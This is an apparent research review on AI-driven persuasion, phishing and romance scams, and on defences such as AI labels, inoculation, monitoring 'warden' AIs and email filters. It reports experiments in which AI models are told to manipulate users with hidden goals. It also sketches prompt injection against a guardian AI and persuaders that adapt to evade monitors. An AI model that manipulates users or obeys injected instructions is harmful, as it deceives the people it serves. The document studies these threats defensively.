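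For *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?* (2025), Heiding and Lermen worked with Reuters journalists to test AI-written phishing emails on 108 older people. The volunteers came from a seniors' community and a seniors' computer club in California, and each received one to three emails. Twelve volunteers (11%) clicked. With a sample this small, the true rate could plausibly be between 6% and 18%.

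The click rate per email was 4.5% (12 of 268), close to the 3.9% for generic emails at the university that Czybik and colleagues studied. The trial had no younger participants and no human-written emails for comparison, so we can't tell whether age or AI made people more likely to click. One person who clicked, a retired physician aged 85, had recently almost lost money in a real scam, but the bank declined the transaction.

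In a romance scam, criminals may spend weeks or months gaining someone's trust before steering them to a fake investment platform. Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025), in *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, simulated the trust-building stage with 22 volunteers, who each chatted on WhatsApp for seven days with a human and an AI agent, without knowing that one of them was an AI. On the last day, each partner asked them to install a harmless app. About 46% of the volunteers (roughly ten people) did so for the AI and 18% (roughly four) for the human. The volunteers also reported trusting the AI more, and one described it as a very good listener.

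The human partners were university staff with six hours of training, so experienced scammers might have done better. The two partners also recommended different apps. The volunteers had agreed to spend at least 15 minutes a day with each partner, whereas real scammers have to find people willing to reply.

Gressel and colleagues also interviewed 145 people from inside scam operations, many of whom had been trafficked and forced to work there. The researchers began asking about AI in late 2024, and all 34 people interviewed from then on said ChatGPT was part of the daily work, for example to translate messages or draft replies. The insiders said trafficked labor was still cheaper than having AI run the conversations by itself. In one operation the researchers mapped, 87% of the staff did the early, scripted chatting, so cheaper AI could replace most of the workforce. Senior staff handled the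 last stage, when the victim hands over money, and the researchers expect people to keep doing that stage.

All of these trials used text, so they did not measure how well people resist a cloned voice on the telephone, which gives them less time to think.

### What makes AI persuasive

Experiments on persuasion usually measure opinions instead of clicks. Participants rate their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, talk with an AI model that argues for one side, and rate the statement again. The effect is the difference between their average final rating and that of a control group. With an effect of 10 points, everyone might have moved by 10 points, or one person in five by 50, so it does not mean that 10% of people changed sides.

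Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, tested how persuasive 19 models were on 707 political issues, using 76,977 British adults. The average effect was 9.4 points, compared with people who had no persuasive conversation. GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive in conversation than in a 200-word message.

The most effective instruction was to tell the model to give people facts and evidence, which raised its persuasive effect from 8.3 to 10.6 points. Some techniques that human campaigners use, such as appealing to the listener's moral values, did worse than just telling the model to be persuasive. Adapting the argument to the individual added only about 0.4 points.

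Personalization therefore seems to matter much more in phishing than in political argument. A coworker's name in a phishing email gives the recipient false evidence about who sent it, but knowing a listener's age or party doesn't give a model better arguments in a debate about housing policy.

How a developer trains a model also matters more than how large it is. Training a model with ten times as much computing power added about 1.6 points to its persuasive effect, but two versions of GPT-4o of about the same size differed by 3.5 points because OpenAI had trained them differently in the later stages. The researchers also built a reward model, which predicts how far each possible reply will shift the user's opinion. By generating at least 12 replies at every turn and sending the one predicted to shift opinion most, they raised the effect of a small open model from about 6 points to about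 9. This made a model that nobody can recall once a propagandist has downloaded it as persuasive as the older of the two GPT-4o versions.

This persuasiveness came with lower accuracy. When the newer GPT-4o was told to use information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The researchers estimate that a model with every persuasive feature they tested would move opinions by 15.9 points, and that about 30% of its claims would be inaccurate, nearly twice the usual share.

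The false claims seem to be a side effect of making more claims, not what persuaded people. When the researchers told one model to invent information, it made more false claims but did not become more persuasive. A different training method made the small and large open models more accurate without making them less persuasive. Developers may therefore be able to reduce the falsehoods, but the model would still change people's minds.

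In a 2025 paper in *Nature*, Lin and colleagues tested whether AI could persuade voters in the United States, Canada and Poland. According to Akbulut and colleagues, the AI persuaded voters by presenting relevant facts and evidence.

### AI against debaters and canvassers

Newer models can persuade people better than experts can. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) paired 6,923 people with either an AI model or a human persuader for a text conversation, without telling them which. The models included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. The control group chatted with an AI model about a neutral subject. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who helped choose the issues and were paid for about eight hours of preparation. The best persuaders in most groups could win up to £1,000.

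| Human persuaders | Effect on opinions (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

In the coaching, 43 of the debaters practiced against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written in their place. They became only slightly more persuasive, and the improvement could have been due to chance.

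AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can write. It replied in less than a second with an average of 294 words, while debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When AI had to write as briefly and slowly as a debater, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, and checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12.

A chatbot company could impose a similar limit, which would reduce AI's persuasive effect by about 4 points. But AI would still be as persuasive as a coached debater, and users would dislike waiting a minute and a half for two sentences. The limit would also slow down useful answers.

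Participants were poor at noticing when they were being misled. Whether they thought their partner had lied was almost unrelated to the share of false claims in the conversation (a correlation of 0.05, where 1 is a perfect match). This is a serious problem for any defense that relies on the listener's judgment, because the developer can check a model's claims far more easily than someone reading 294 words at a time.

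Most of the effect wore off. In September 2026, typically ten months after the conversation, the researchers asked participants for their opinions again, and 2,782 replied. Among them, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero.

In the 2025 experiments, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect on opinions remained after one month. If the effect had kept fading at that rate, almost none of it would have remained after ten months (0.4^10 ≈ 0.0001). Although the experiments used different people and models, the two results together suggest that most of a change in opinion fades quickly and a small part lasts.

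### Opinions, clicks and other actions

A defense may work against clicks on phishing emails but not against shifts in opinion, or the reverse. A click can cause harm immediately, even if the victim no longer believes the email the next day, whereas a change of opinion has to last until the person votes or otherwise acts on it.

Measuring opinions is also a poor way to predict what people will do. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, had AI models ask 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament. To sign, participants had to enter their name and email address on a separate website. They were 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign in the first experiment, and 19.7 points more likely in the second, than people who had chatted with AI about something neutral. These figures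 are differences in the share of people who signed, so they can't be compared directly with points on an opinion scale.

The versions of AI that changed the most opinions did not collect the most signatures, and the correlation between the two effects was only 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and method. In the second experiment, giving people information about the issue was among the best ways to change their opinions but the worst way to get them to sign. It raised signing by 16.2 points, compared with 23.7 for a mix of techniques that included appealing to emotion and asking for small commitments first.

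A likely explanation is that the AI changed some people's opinions and other people's actions. Opinions changed mostly among people who had not supported the petition, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who already supported it. A developer that tests only whether its model changes minds could miss the model's ability to get people to act on views they already hold.

AI also persuaded people to give money. In the study with debaters and canvassers, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years. When participants received another £1 about four and a half months later, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on what they gave, though a charity or a swindler may need only one payment.

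Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind measured both opinions and actions. Their control group read slanted cards instead of having a neutral chat, so the results indicate how much AI adds to the effect of ordinary one-sided material. They reported odds instead of points. They also measured everything in the same session, so the results don't show how long the effects last.

On public policy, AI was better than the cards at changing people's opinions and getting them to agree to sign a petition. It was about equally effective whether or not the researchers had told it to manipulate people, although 30.3% of its replies contained a manipulative technique when it was told to and 8.8% when it wasn't. In the finance test, participants who talked with AI were more likely to invest part of a bonus in the way they had just chosen. AI was weakest on health. When it was given a goal but not told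 to manipulate, people who already leaned toward the supplement it favored were less likely than those who read the cards to become more convinced.

Results from India differed from those in Britain and the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons. Most of the other persuasion experiments described here recruited only British adults, so their figures may not apply elsewhere.

### What consent and payment do to the results

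Researchers generally have to ask people before experimenting on them, and this affects phishing and persuasion studies in different ways. Volunteers who know that a study concerns email may be more careful than usual. Heiding and Lermen think this lowered the click rate among their older volunteers, particularly because some got several test emails within days. But volunteers may also trust emails that seem related to the study. This could partly explain why more than half clicked on personalized emails in the 101-person experiment, far more than at the university where the emails arrived as part of routine training.

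Paying participants probably makes the effects in persuasion experiments larger, because it secures attention that an advertiser or campaign would have to win. Participants in the contest with debaters earned about £12 an hour, and half of their conversations lasted at least 14 minutes. Outside an experiment, many of them would have closed the window after the first long message.

Paid participants may also give the answers they think researchers want. The lasting effect in the 2026 follow-up is some evidence against this, since people would have little reason to keep pretending for ten months. This bias is harder to rule out for effects measured minutes after a conversation, including those measured at Google DeepMind.

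The stakes were also low. Participants risked a £1 bonus, signed a petition or installed a harmless app. Someone who gives away 21 pence more after a pleasant chat may still refuse to transfer their savings. But no ethics board would let researchers use the threats and weeks of pressure that scammers use, so the experiments may understate what a determined criminal could achieve.

### Attention outside experiments

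Skeptics mostly accept that AI can change opinions in an experiment but doubt that it will have much effect on elections. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, point out that a message has to reach people before they can accept it. After two survey experiments and a simulation of real campaigning, they concluded that campaigns could scale up their usual methods much more easily than chatbot conversations. They did not think chatbots posed a substantial threat to democracies at the time, but they expected the risk to grow as more people used chatbots.

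The effect of persuasive conversations on overall opinion depends on how many people have them. If 2% of voters had a conversation that moved them by 12.9 points, the average opinion of all voters would move by roughly a quarter of a point. Ten months later, with 1.9 of those points remaining, the average shift would be about 0.04 points. An advertisement that moved people by half a point would shift the average more if it reached most voters.

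*Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026) argues more broadly that the fears are probably exaggerated. Most people follow little political news, and the paper predicts that this will continue even when AI is everywhere, with AI mostly reinforcing what people already read and do. Campaigns may also lose support if voters find out that they are using AI. In *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (2026), people in the United States and Britain judged AI outreach by campaigns negatively. However, they were reacting to the prospect of such messages, and someone who disapproves of AI canvassing in general might still answer a friendly text.

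The strongest reply to the skeptics is that people already talk with AI by choice. Hundreds of millions use chatbots each week, sometimes to discuss politics, and some campaigns reportedly use AI to hold text conversations with voters. Someone who talks with the same chatbot every day could be persuaded again before the effect of the last conversation has faded. Hackenburg and colleagues leave it to future research whether these effects add up, and nobody has measured it. Until someone measures it, the skeptics have the better argument about elections, because the large effects come from long conversations that few voters would have with a campaign.

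Their argument applies less to fraud. A political campaign needs to sway many thousands of people, and each vote matters little by itself, but a scammer can contact a million people, be ignored by nearly all of them and still profit from the few who reply. Those few give their attention willingly, often for weeks, and AI has been most persuasive under that condition.

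## Experiments on labels, warnings, inoculation and AI helpers

A defense against a persuasive chatbot has to reach the person before or during the conversation. Researchers have tried telling people that the text comes from AI, teaching them how manipulation works, and giving them a second AI that monitors the chatbot. The second AI has had the largest effects, although its task was easier in the tests than it would be in practice.

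### Labels that name AI as the source

*Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people discount a message when they know that AI wrote it. In July 2024, the researchers showed 1,601 Americans a message by GPT-4o in favor of a policy that few people have firm views on, such as paying college athletes. They told some participants that an expert AI model wrote the message, told others that a human policy expert did, and told the rest nothing about the author. The messages raised support by 9.7 points on a 100-point scale, whatever the label.

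Of the participants who saw the AI label, 94.6% believed it, so they had not overlooked it. Compared with no label, the AI label changed the effect by only 0.1 points (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 2.0), so it is unlikely to have removed more than about 18% of the effect. Older participants may be an exception, as they responded less well to the AI label than to the human one.

Earlier studies had disagreed about the effect of AI labels. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the research, describes an experiment in which people found arguments labeled as AI-written significantly less persuasive than identical arguments labeled as human-written. In another, the AI label lowered people's opinion of the source's competence but not their willingness to use its advice.

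Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, repeated the test with live conversations in which 1,500 British adults chatted with a persuasive model about one of 60 policies. The model moved opinions by 12.6 points without a label and by 13.1 with a prominent AI label. They suggest that the label gave people no new information, because at least 98% of participants in every group recognized that they were talking to an AI. This can't fully explain the earlier result, because 39% of people who saw no label in the experiment by Gallegos and colleagues thought a human had written the message. The label there gave many readers new information and still made no difference. People seem to judge a factual argument mostly by what it contains.

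Labels can also mislead readers about unlabeled items. When only some items carry a warning, people find the others more credible, and explaining the labeling policy does not remove this "implied truth effect", according to the research review in *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026). Dishonest senders are the most likely to omit labels, so they may benefit from this effect. Honest senders who label their content may lose credibility, since *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) found that labels make content seem less accurate but do little else. Labels identify who made the content, so they reduce the perceived accuracy of true articles as much as false ones.

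### Disclosing what the AI is trying to do

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr also showed a third group the chatbot's instructions. Before the conversation, participants read on a card which policy the chatbot would argue for, how it would argue, and that it had orders to hide its goal. With this disclosure, opinions moved by 6.3 points, about half as much as in the other groups, and the estimated effect of the disclosure was protective on all 60 policies. Participants in this group reported arguing back more in their own minds. They also wrote slightly more messages than the group without a label, so they did not protect themselves by leaving early.

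The card combined several pieces of information, so the experiment can't show which mattered. The experiment also relied on an honest campaign. A scammer would not publish a chatbot's instructions, and a company might describe them misleadingly. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr therefore want such disclosures to be binding and open to audit.

Disclosure helped shoppers much less. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) secretly marked a random fifth of an e-book catalog as sponsored, then had 2,012 frequent readers choose a book to keep. Readers who used an ordinary search page with sponsored books near the top chose a sponsored book 22.4% of the time. Those who talked with an AI model instructed to promote the sponsored books chose one 61.2% of the time. With a warning in advance and a "Sponsored" label on each promoted book, the rate fell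 only to 55.5%, a drop that could be due to chance.

One possible reason is that a sponsored book can still be good. Readers who had talked with the model that promoted sponsored books were about as likely as the others to keep their choice when offered a dollar instead, so many of them may have known about the sponsorship and not minded. Someone who learns that a chatbot has been instructed to change their politics has more reason to resist. But even with the labels in view, readers scored only 35% on average when asked which books the system had favored.

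People can also trust an AI system less and still follow its advice. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) tested labels on a sycophantic model, one that flatters users and agrees with them too readily. Among 2,610 participants, labels describing this tendency slightly lowered trust in the model but had limited effect on whether people took its advice.

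### Teaching the technique in advance

Inoculation tries to prepare people before they meet a manipulator. The psychologist William McGuire proposed it in 1961 by analogy with vaccines, as *From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (2026) recounts. A teacher shows people a weak version of a misleading argument and explains what is wrong with it, so that they can answer a stronger version later. A lesson can cover one false claim or a technique that many false claims share. People who have learned to recognize a false dichotomy, which presents two choices as the only ones, can in principle spot it in an argument about vaccines or immigration that nobody warned them about. Teaching a technique is more like fixing a class of software flaws than blocking one known attack.

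In the best-known trial, reported in 2022, Jon Roozenbeek and colleagues ran 90-second ads before YouTube videos. The ads covered manipulation techniques such as scapegoating and emotional language, and about 5.4 million users saw them.

Critics suspect that inoculation makes people distrust everything without improving *d*′, their ability to tell false from true. Some early evidence could not rule this out. After playing *Bad News*, a game in which the player spreads misinformation, people rated misleading tweets as less reliable, but a player who had only become more cynical would do the same. To distinguish the two effects, researchers have to test true messages as well.

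Experimental results mostly favor inoculation. *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026) cites a meta-analysis of 33 experiments with 37,075 participants, which found that inoculation improved discernment without causing general distrust. It also cites five studies with 7,286 participants, in which lessons about emotional manipulation helped people recognize it, but helped them tell true from false only when the researchers also reminded them to think about accuracy. This makes sense, because true news can also be written to frighten people.

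*A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (2026) compared a briefing on the methods of misinformation with an accuracy reminder. In answer to critics, it concludes that the briefing improves people's judgement without making them cynical. *When Truth Misleads* (2026) raises a different difficulty, arguing that people who already distrust the institution behind a lesson may dismiss it or even shift their views in the opposite direction.

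Most of this evidence concerns posts and headlines rather than conversations. Poonsiriwong and colleagues briefed some participants before they talked with a manipulative chatbot. These participants followed 60% of its manipulative suggestions, compared with 72% for people who had no briefing. Participants who also practiced writing a manipulative message followed 59%. Neither reduction was statistically significant, but each group had only 30 people, so the experiment could easily have missed a real benefit.

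### A short warning before a chat

A simpler warning has done better in larger trials. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) had some participants read a short paragraph before a conversation with a language model. It said that language models can sound confident without being balanced, and that someone can "prompt" them to persuade or manipulate. The model then argued against the participant's view, or in a random direction if the participant was near the middle. Across two experiments with 3,208 Americans, using GPT-4.1 and Grok 4.5, warnings cut the change in opinion by 48% (95% confidence interval 37% to 60%).

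Telling participants which side the model would take added no detectable benefit. Together with the failure of plain AI labels, this suggests that people need to know that an AI may have a motive and can work out the rest during the conversation. Such a warning is also easier to deliver than the disclosure that Rauchfleisch and Jungherr tested, because a school or browser maker can give it without the persuader's help.

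The absolute gain was small, with the warnings reducing the change in opinion by an average of about 2 points out of 100. It is also unclear whether people became more discerning or only more stubborn. Orchinik and Rand found no significant fall in general trust in AI, which is mildly reassuring, but they did not test whether the warning also weakens accurate persuasion. An experiment could settle this by giving the same warning before conversations with an honest model and a dishonest one.

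These trials also do not show how long the protection lasts, because they measured it within minutes. Unlike security lessons, a warning before every chat would not fade from memory, but people would probably stop reading it. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr expect disclosures to weaken in the same way.

### A second AI that watches the conversation

All of these methods leave people to spot manipulation by themselves. An AI helper does part of that work for them, and its maker can update it as quickly as any other model.

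*LLM Wardens* (Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues, 2026) tested a "warden", a model that reads a user's whole conversation with another AI and, after each of that AI's messages, either stays silent or privately advises the user. It cannot block anything. Participants made four decisions with an AI adviser, such as which of two candidates to hire or which fund to invest in. In two of the decisions, chosen at random, the adviser had a hidden goal, such as selling the fund with the high broker fee. The warden was an older and weaker model than the adviser.

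Poonsiriwong and colleagues built a helper in the form of an animated dog that sits beside the chat and barks when a classifier detects manipulation. In one version, the user can dismiss the dog's question and carry on. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* tested a more detailed display. After the chatbot's third reply, users see a notice that the chatbot could be manipulative. From then on, a tag marks each manipulative reply, and users can click it to see the manipulative phrase, the name of the tactic and the hidden motive it may serve.

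| Helper | People compared | What the researchers measured | Without helper | With helper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warden | 120 | Decisions that went the manipulative adviser's way | 65.4% | 30.4% |
| Barking dog, question can be dismissed | 60 | Manipulative suggestions that people followed | 71.7% | 53.7% |
| DISARM display | 488 | Change in belief toward the chatbot's hidden aim | 15.3 points | 3.3 points |

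The dog's effect was clearest in the choice of a hotel. The chatbot praised a hotel that cost more and had lower ratings than its neighbor. Half of the people without a helper chose it, compared with 13% of those with the dog. Yet 80% of participants across the whole experiment never marked a single manipulative message as suspicious, and people with the dog were no more aware of manipulation afterwards. Teachers and employers who test whether people can name a trick may therefore not be measuring whether they can resist it. Another group had to write an answer before the chat could continue. That group followed 63% of the suggestions, which was not significantly different from the group without a helper.

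The DISARM result looks the strongest, but the display used information that no real helper would have. The researchers made the manipulative chatbot write down its tactic before each reply and took the tags from that plan. They had first tried an ordinary classifier and given up on it. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, it agreed with two human judges at between 0.01 and 0.11. The judges agreed with each other only moderately, at between 0.35 and 0.49. Detection seems to work best on crude manipulation, which people need least help with. In the dog experiment, where the chatbot was told to describe one option in several warm sentences and the other in a single flat one, two human judges had reached 0.78, probably because the manipulation was much cruder.

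It is also unclear how much of the benefit comes from the detection. Everyone who used DISARM saw a notice that the chatbot could be manipulative, and Orchinik and Rand halved persuasion with a warning alone. A fair test of the tags would need a group that saw only the notice. Wachowiak and colleagues leave the same question open for their warden. When they replaced the human participants with AI models, an instruction to be skeptical worked nearly as well as many wardens, though several wardens did better.

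One encouraging result from those simulations is that a warden apparently doesn't need to be as capable as the manipulative adviser to be useful. Advisers succeeded 34.7% of the time without a warden, 13.5% with a weak one and 10.8% with one as capable as the adviser. Noticing manipulation may be easier than carrying it out. But the researchers also found that no single AI model predicted human decisions well, so the result still needs to be tested with people.

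A helper can also show users the opposing argument. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) had two AI debaters defend opposite statements before a judge for three rounds, with neither allowed to concede. According to the title, human judges benefited. With debate, a helper doesn't have to decide what counts as manipulation, but users have to read two arguments instead of one.

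### What a helper's mistakes cost

When the adviser was honest, the warden reduced the share of people who made the right decision by 8.6 percentage points. In the hiring task, it often mistook an ordinary discussion of two candidates' strengths for steering. Some of the caution did no harm. For instance, people who refused an honest coding assistant access to a folder usually offered to upload the specific files it needed.

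Whether the warden does more good than harm depends on how common manipulation is. Let *m* be the share of conversations in which the adviser is manipulative. The warden prevents 35.0 bad decisions per hundred manipulative conversations and causes 8.6 per hundred honest ones, so it breaks even when

35.0 × *m* = 8.6 × (1 − *m*),

which gives *m* ≈ 0.20. If fewer than about one adviser in five is manipulative, this warden causes more bad decisions than it prevents. The calculation treats all bad decisions as equally costly, but losing money to a crooked broker is usually worse than passing up sound advice. If being manipulated costs ten times as much, the break-even share falls to about 2.4%. A bank might sensibly switch such a helper on only for large transfers.

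The dog has the same problem with false alarms. The version that people could dismiss barked at about 87% of the scripted manipulative messages and 23% of the others. About two-thirds of its barks were correct, because the researchers had scripted manipulation into 10 of every 28 messages. If only one message in a hundred were manipulative, the formula for false alarms given earlier implies that fewer than 4% of its barks would be correct.

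People may also believe a helper when it is wrong. Poonsiriwong and colleagues describe an experiment with a system that monitored information as people received it. The system helped people tell true claims from false ones, but when it made mistakes, it led them away from accurate content.

### Using the same ability to correct and to mislead

Persuasion by AI can make people's beliefs more accurate. In 2024, Thomas Costello and colleagues asked people why they believed a conspiracy theory, then had an AI model answer those reasons with evidence. Belief fell by about a fifth, and the reduction lasted, as Rani, Danry and colleagues (2025) recount in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*. In a follow-up, the effect disappeared when the researchers told the model to persuade people without counterevidence. *Personalized Large Language Models Can Increase the Belief Accuracy of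 Social Networks* (2025) found that people who received personalized replies from an AI bot moved closer to the facts than a control group did.

*Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) tested such conversations in both directions. In four studies, participants named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and the researchers randomly assigned the model to argue for or against it. Because participants were undecided, the model had equal room to move them either way. It could talk people into a conspiracy theory as well as out of one. Before participants left, the researchers had the model correct its false claims in a second conversation.

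A helper that looks only for manipulative technique would have trouble telling these conversations apart, because a persuader can argue a false case as patiently as a true one, with evidence that seems just as relevant. The helper would have to check the facts, which people do poorly by themselves, as the contest with elite debaters showed. But fact-checking won't catch a persuader who says only true things and leaves out relevant facts.

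### A personal AI guardian

Some writers want every person to have a permanent helper of this kind. *The Voice* (2024) proposes a "White Hat AI" that detects manipulation in anything from phishing emails to conspiracy theories and slows people down in risky situations without deciding for them. *Guardian Angels*, an essay by Gwern, goes further and proposes a model that learns continuously from one person's writing and corrections until it can act on that person's values, and that screens every incoming message. Gwern, who has founded a startup to build such guardians, describes a great-aunt who no longer trusted herself with phone calls because of scams and let her daughter screen them all. Gwern expects AI to put most people in the great-aunt's position within a few years.

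Someone has to choose the guardian's standards. In the investment task, the warden sometimes treated an honest adviser's interest in the highest average return as a sign of manipulation, and encouraged people who were already worried about the worst case. Investors are entitled to decide how much risk to take, so the warden was imposing a preference while appearing to protect them. Wachowiak and colleagues also worry that a warden could treat some value systems with more suspicion than others. *The Voice* suggests letting people choose among many guardians built to open standards, while Gwern would have each guardian learn its standards from its user.

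A guardian that learns a user's values may also learn their blind spots. Someone who half believes a conspiracy theory would train it to let through more arguments for that theory. Copying a person's values also doesn't guarantee that the guardian will be loyal to that person. A neutral guardian could disagree with the user more easily, but its maker would decide what counts as reasonable. Poonsiriwong and colleagues recommend at least keeping the guardian separate from the company whose chatbot it watches, and eventually running it on the user's device, because it reads private conversations.

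Rani and colleagues looked for signs of dependence in a month-long study. Their 67 participants judged whether news items were real, discussed them with an AI model, and then judged new items alone. Accuracy rose by 21% with the AI's help, but by the fourth week, accuracy on the new items after each discussion had fallen by 15.3% compared with the start. This drop may reflect tiredness or carelessness by the end of a session rather than a loss of skill, because accuracy without help before each discussion did not change significantly. That also means a month of practice with the AI produced no measurable improvement in participants' unaided judgment.

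Dependence on an AI helper matters less if the helper is reliable and always present. Few people worry, for example, that spam filters have left them unable to sort spam by hand. Dependence matters more if the helper works in one app but not on phone calls, or if the company behind it starts selling influence over its users.

### A persuader that adapts to the guardian

No published experiment appears to have tested a personal guardian against a persuader that learns to get past it. The DISARM chatbot changed tactics when users resisted, but it could not see the tags, and the warden sent its advice privately. Both tests were therefore closer to fixed attacks on AI models than to the adaptive attacks Nasr and colleagues used.

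Scammers could test pitches on a popular guardian, as on any widely used model, until one drew no warning, then send that pitch to everyone who relied on the guardian. This would be harder if guardians differed from person to person, which is an argument for Gwern's design.

A guardian also has to read the attacker's words, which exposes it to prompt injection. A scam message could contain a hidden instruction to report the sender as trustworthy. Gwern argues that a model built around a single user would find such an instruction absurd, but nobody has shown this. Running the guardian on the user's own device may make it more vulnerable, since the downloadable models in Google DeepMind's tests had almost no resistance.

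Salvi and colleagues offer the closest evidence that a persuader might lose influence by hiding from a guardian. When they told the shopping model to conceal its aim, readers' score for identifying the promoted books fell from 17.9% to 9.5%, but the share who chose a sponsored book also fell, from 61.2% to 40.7%. A guardian that forced persuaders to be that subtle would help even if it never caught them. But the model was only following an instruction to be discreet. A persuader that could practice against the guardian might learn to stay hidden without losing as much influence.

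## Filters in use: email, calls and messages

Few people have a personal AI guardian, but almost everyone with an email account has a filter, and the company that runs the filter can improve it for all users at once. Phone makers now offer similar protection for calls and texts.

### How an email filter works

An email filter first checks whether a message really comes from the domain in the sender's address. A bank can publish a list of the servers that may send its mail, and those servers can add a digital signature to each message. The recipient's mail system checks both, and the bank can ask it to reject messages that fail. This makes it hard for a stranger to use the bank's exact address. But a criminal can register a domain that differs by one letter and pass both checks, because the message does come from that domain.

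The filter then checks the reputation of the sender and of any links. A domain registered yesterday that already sends thousands of messages looks suspicious, as does a link that other users have reported. Criminals can get around this by sending from a trusted organization. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a phishing email that passed reputation checks because it came from a public-sector domain.

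Next, a classifier scores the content, including the wording, layout and attachments, but it can't read some content. The email from the public-sector domain had a password-protected attachment and gave the password in the message, so the recipient could open the file but an ordinary scanner might not be able to.

The filter combines these results and blocks the message, delivers it or marks it, for example by moving it to the junk folder or adding a warning. A stricter setting catches more scams but also loses more legitimate mail, and missing a job offer can harm someone more than receiving a dozen pieces of spam. Extra time can help the filter judge doubtful messages. ITPro's *Google claims to block 99.9% of phishing attacks using machine learning* describes an older version of Gmail's filter that delayed fewer than 0.05% of messages for closer analysis. That version could also warn users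 when they clicked a link, by which time Google might have learned more about the site.

A filter can also act after delivery. Microsoft (2026) removes messages from inboxes if it later recognizes them as malicious. It also uses a language model to sort the emails that employees report, which could spare security teams many false reports. By the company's own figures, analysts who use this tool identify 6.5 times as many malicious alerts.

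### What language models add and take away

A language model can recognize a request for a password even when the wording is new, unlike a list of suspicious phrases. According to Google's *Email scams surge over the holiday*, a language model that the company trained on phishing, malware and spam blocks 20% more spam than before and reviews 1,000 times as many user reports each day. Gmail users reported 35% fewer scams in the first month of the 2024 holiday season than a year earlier. These are Google's own figures, and reports could also have fallen because criminals sent fewer scams or users reported a smaller share of them.

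Filters used to rely on spelling mistakes and repeated text to identify criminals' emails, but emails written with AI have neither. Filters then have to find something else the messages share, such as a link, a server or a bank account. Criminals can replace these too, but that is harder than rewording an email.

Hasan, BusiReddyGari and colleagues (2025), in *Phishing Email Detection Using Large Language Models*, tested whether language models still catch phishing emails that have no spelling mistakes. They took 189 phishing emails that three models had almost always caught and had GPT-4o rewrite them in polished business language, with the same requests. Claude Sonnet 4 then missed 12.7% of them, GPT-4o missed 4.2% and Grok-3 missed none. Grok-3's perfect score is less impressive given how readily it flags mail. In another part of the study, it flagged 24.1% of harmless English emails,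 ten times as many as Claude.

All three models are old for late 2026, and newer ones may well do better. False alarms were also more common in other languages. When the researchers translated the emails into Bangla, Chinese and Hindi, Claude's false alarm rate rose from 2.4% to 24.1%, so a filter that works well for English speakers could be nearly useless for speakers of other languages.

### Detection rates and false alarms

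Gmail blocks more than 99.9% of spam, phishing and malware, according to Google's *Email that keeps your private information safe*. The company also says it blocks nearly 10 million spam emails a minute, or about 14 billion a day. If it missed 0.1%, about 14 million unwanted emails a day would reach inboxes.

The share of all unwanted mail that a filter blocks is also a poor measure of how well it stops the most dangerous messages. Czybik and colleagues cite an estimate that spear phishing makes up 0.1% of phishing emails, so a filter could miss all the spear phishing and still block 99.9% of phishing.

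Filters have the same base-rate problem as employees. Suppose one message in 1,000 is malicious, and a filter catches 99% of malicious messages and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones. In a million messages, it would raise 990 correct alarms and 999 false ones, so about half of its alarms would be false.

The table applies the same base rate to published results. The first row uses Microsoft's own figures, as Redmond Magazine (2025) reported them. The email tests are from Hasan and colleagues, who gave each model a short instruction and 200 emails, 20 of them phishing. The website tests are from *How Can We Effectively Use LLMs for Phishing Detection?* (2025).

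| Filter or model | Malicious items caught | Harmless items flagged | Share of alarms that would be right at 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's email filter (vendor's figures) | 99.997% | 0.001% | 99% |
| Example in the text | 99% | 0.1% | 50% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, emails | 80% | 1.7% | 5% |
| GPT-4o, emails | 100% | 3.5% | 3% |
| GPT, websites | 93.9% | 2.9% | 3% |
| Gemini, websites | 90.5% | 6.2% | 1% |

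The first row assumes that Microsoft's 0.003% miss rate is a share of malicious messages. If it is instead a share of all mail, the filter would catch only 97% of malicious messages at this base rate, though 99% of the messages it flags would still be malicious. Microsoft's count of wrongly blocked mail may also be too low, since people rarely complain about blocked messages they don't know about.

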